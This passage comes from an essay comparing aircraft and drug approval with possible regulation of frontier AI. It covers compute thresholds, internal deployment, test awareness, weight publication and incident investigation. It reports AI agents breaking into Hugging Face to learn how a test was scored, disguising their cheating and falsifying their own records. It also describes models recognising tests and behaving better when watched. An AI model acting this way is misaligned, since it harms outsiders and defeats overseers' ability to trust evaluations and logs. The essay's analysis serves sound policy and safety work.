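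Carpenter and Ezell still see a possible role for approval. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and a 1906 law let the government remove most drugs from sale but not block them beforehand. Officials could start similarly with AI by requiring developers to register models and report incidents, then use what they learn to design better tests. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harm might happen before officials learn these lessons, and might be hard to recover from.

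### A product with no fixed form

The FAA approves a design that engineers have specified in drawings. An AI model's weights are just as definite, but what the model can do also depends on its instructions, its tools, how long it can work and how many copies work together.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart cooperated and achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Testing one agent alone would have underestimated what the group could do. The FAA's procedure for changed aircraft had a similar weakness, because it handled individual changes better than their interactions.

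Nobody can test every version of such a product. A model with 20 optional tools has more than a million combinations of them, even before anyone changes its instructions. Aircraft manufacturers cannot test every combination of speed, weight and altitude either. The FAA approves a range for each, and manufacturers concentrate their tests near the limits. This works because an aircraft usually behaves similarly under similar conditions. If it flies well at 200 and 300 knots, it will almost certainly fly well at 250.

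AI has no comparable rule. A model that is harmless with either a web browser or a payment account might be dangerous with both. A regulator can approve a model for stated uses and reassess it when someone goes beyond them, but it has less reason to be confident about the untested cases in between.

### What a compute threshold misses

Lawmakers have mostly defined the most capable models by the amount of computing used to train them. California's law and the scheme in *Certified Safe* both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, in many cases far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said people often overestimate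 how much computing the company uses.

According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. Counting more strictly would therefore not bring these models over the threshold. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most", so its largest models, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more. In that case the threshold would cover Anthropic's strongest models but not others that are nearly as strong. California's law would not apply to a company that built only the smaller models.

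Any fixed threshold for training computation also exempts more capable models over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^25, the European Union's threshold, in about 15 months.

Enforcement is also harder for smaller training runs. Carpenter and Ezell suggested that officials might detect unreported training because it needs so many chips. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which is hard to hide. A run of 10^25 operations would need only about 2,900 chips for the same period and would attract much less attention.

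In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures the result of training, so a limit based on it would not become outdated just because developers learned to train models with less computing power. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the same measurements for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

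But loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Much recent progress may have come from that stage. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The acceleration roughly coincided with developers' growing emphasis on reinforcement learning.

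Regulators could test a model's abilities directly, but benchmarks soon become too easy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Compute is still useful because officials can know it before training starts and have good reason to ask questions when it is high, but a low figure is a poor reason to exempt a model.

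### A product that can recognise the test

An aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Since 2025, however, developers and outside testers have reported that frontier models often recognise tests, and that some behave better when they recognise one. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card for an earlier Claude model, Mowshowitz counts situational awareness among the most important safety subjects, along with sabotage and deception. Situational awareness is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, including whether it is in a test.

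A model can behave this way without a secret plan. If its training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests, it may learn to behave well only in those situations. In the July incident, the agents also tried to find out how OpenAI's test was scored and to disguise their cheating. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence that a model is safe if harmful models can recognise the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new model in ten has hidden harmful aims, a test catches 90% of those models, and safe models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being harmful. But if harmful models recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well when they do, the test catches only 18% of them, and a model that passes has about an 8% chance of being harmful,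 compared with 10% before the test. Repeating the test helps little, because a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters less when testers find something bad. If it gives working instructions for a weapon, it has that ability whether or not it recognised the test. Good behaviour and low scores are weaker evidence, because a model may be capable of worse behaviour or harder tasks than it showed in the test.

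AI tests need something like the blinding in drug trials. Testers would have to make the tests look like ordinary work, which gets harder as models detect smaller differences. They can base many tests on records of real tasks, but they can't safely give a model a real chance to start an epidemic to see whether it would.

### Harm before release

Both older regimes limit the danger from a product while its maker is still testing it. The FAA requires a special certificate for test flights, keeps them away from crowded areas and bars ordinary passengers. The FDA can stop a drug's first human trial, which normally involves only a few dozen volunteers. In both cases, almost everyone in danger has agreed to take the risk.

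American AI developers generally don't need permission to use a new model internally. The charts that Kaplan published show three models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心. The charts don't show what Anthropic's staff were using these models for.

Anthropic's August risk report describes a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A company that needed permission for internal use would at least have had to explain beforehand how it would prevent this.

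The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and at least one of the models involved was internal, so a rule that applied only to public release would not have prevented it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the activities leading up to the breach began in May, about two months earlier. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely.

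A small drug trial is safer than a large one because the drug can usually harm only the people who take it. But a single AI agent with internet access can harm outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not volunteered for the test. Limiting the number of users is therefore a poor way to make an early AI test safe. A regulator would have to judge what the model could reach, who was watching it and how quickly they could stop it.

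Carpenter and Ezell's plan to learn from incidents works only if companies have to report them. California's law has a similar purpose, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people unprotected, so the law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. But California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Singer and colleagues want the state to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

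Incident reports also leave out much of what happens inside a company from day to day. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accepts that outsiders currently can't see this. It proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to let in would check these figures.

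Even outside reviewers with good access to a company's evidence may not be able to settle the important questions. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Bank supervision may be a better precedent for internal deployment than either aircraft or drugs, because it is continuous and doesn't depend on a product launch. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators receive hundreds of measurements from each bank every quarter. An AI regulator would need far fewer people to monitor a handful of developers, but the monitoring would have to continue all year.

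### Replacement and recall

The 737 has been in service since the 1960s, and a successful drug may sell for decades. But a frontier model may have a successor within months, so evidence from its use soon applies to an old product. Drug companies often fail to complete promised post-approval studies within five years, and most AI models would be out of date long before then. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later.

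A regulator could keep up with AI updates by reviewing a new model fully and then checking only what each update changes. The FAA did this with successive versions of the 737. This approach saves time, but small risks add up. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw that a quick review misses, ten updates have nearly a 10% chance of introducing at least one.

Because developers replace models quickly, customers can often go back to the previous one, which makes a model easier to withdraw. A developer that hosts its model, on computers it owns or rents, can also cut off every customer within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. In 1937, by contrast, the FDA had to send out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles of a poisonous medicine, according to *Certified Safe*. When regulators ground an aircraft, airlines may have no replacement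 for months.

Being able to withdraw an AI system quickly is a reason to accept more uncertainty about harms that build up slowly and that somebody would notice, such as bad medical advice. But withdrawal doesn't undo harm that has already happened, such as an agent stealing data or copying it to another computer.

No one can withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights. The FAA can order owners to repair an aircraft because it knows who they are and inspectors can check the work. Nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded a model. The developer can't repair or delete downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards with further training without telling anyone.

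Regulators should therefore treat publishing a model's weights as a separate decision that needs stronger evidence. They could require a period of hosted use first, which would reveal common problems while the developer could still fix them. Hosted use would not show what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so testers would need to remove the safeguards themselves and examine that version too.

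An AI model can still do harm after a regulator refuses to approve it. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug usually goes unused and poses little risk, but a failed AI model can still be stolen or used inside the company. A regulator that refused to approve a model would also need the power to decide how the company stored it and who could use it.

### Where AI is easier to regulate

Only a few companies build frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work best in an industry with few firms, because officials can get to know each one and the firms can afford to comply. Cheaper training could erode this advantage by bringing in more developers. Many more companies already deploy models that others have built, and a regulator couldn't watch all of those companies as closely.

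AI testers can also make comparisons that drug researchers can't. A patient who has taken a drug can't live through the same months again without it, so researchers have to compare groups of different people. An AI tester can give two identical copies of a model the same task and let only one use a web browser. Any difference between the results then comes from the browser or from randomness in the model's answers. The tester can repeat the comparison thousands of times without putting people at risk, provided the copies stay contained.

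AI investigators have a similar advantage after an accident. Nobody could ask the pilots of the Lion Air aircraft what they were thinking or repeat the flight with the same crew. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of AI incidents to get complete transcripts, interview staff and rerun the models to reproduce what happened. They could also search the training data for similar incidents and, in a more thorough investigation, train a model without some of that data to see how it behaved.

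Wijk and colleagues had some of this access. They received more than a thousand transcripts from OpenAI and published their findings about six weeks after the attack. However, OpenAI could still redact the report. The investigators also found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. Logs are good evidence only if they are stored where the model can't change them, and people who run published weights on their own computers may keep no logs.

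### Which features would have to change

Some of these differences mean that a regulator cannot borrow a feature of aircraft or drug approval, because no version of it could do the same job for AI. Other features could still be borrowed but would have to be used differently.

| Feature of the older regimes | Effect of the difference | What an AI regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| One approval for the whole product | Defeated for general-purpose models | Separate approval for stated uses, tools and numbers of agents |
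| Safety through small early trials | Defeated for harms that can reach outsiders | Containment that works even for a single copy |
| Withdrawal after a mistaken approval | Defeated for published weights, but faster for hosted models | Stronger evidence before anyone publishes the weights |
| Good test behaviour as evidence of good behaviour in use | Defeated where models recognise the test | Monitoring in real use and ways to examine the model's inner workings |
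| Permission before the first risky test | Changes form | A check before internal use as well as before release |
| A fixed definition of which products need approval | Changes form | A compute threshold that officials update, combined with tests of ability |
| A review lasting many months | Changes form | A full review of major models and quick checks of updates |
| Investigation after an accident | Changes form and becomes more powerful | A legal right to the logs and to rerun the model |

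Some of these failures may not be permanent. A better recall procedure won't help with published files, because they will always be easy to copy. But models' ability to recognize tests might become a less serious problem if researchers learn to read a model's aims from its internal workings. Carpenter and Ezell describe early research of this kind, most of it on small models, and consider it an open question whether the methods will reveal much about large ones. Until the methods do, a regulator can use tests to find dangerous abilities, but should be much less willing to accept them as proof that a model has no hidden harmful aims.
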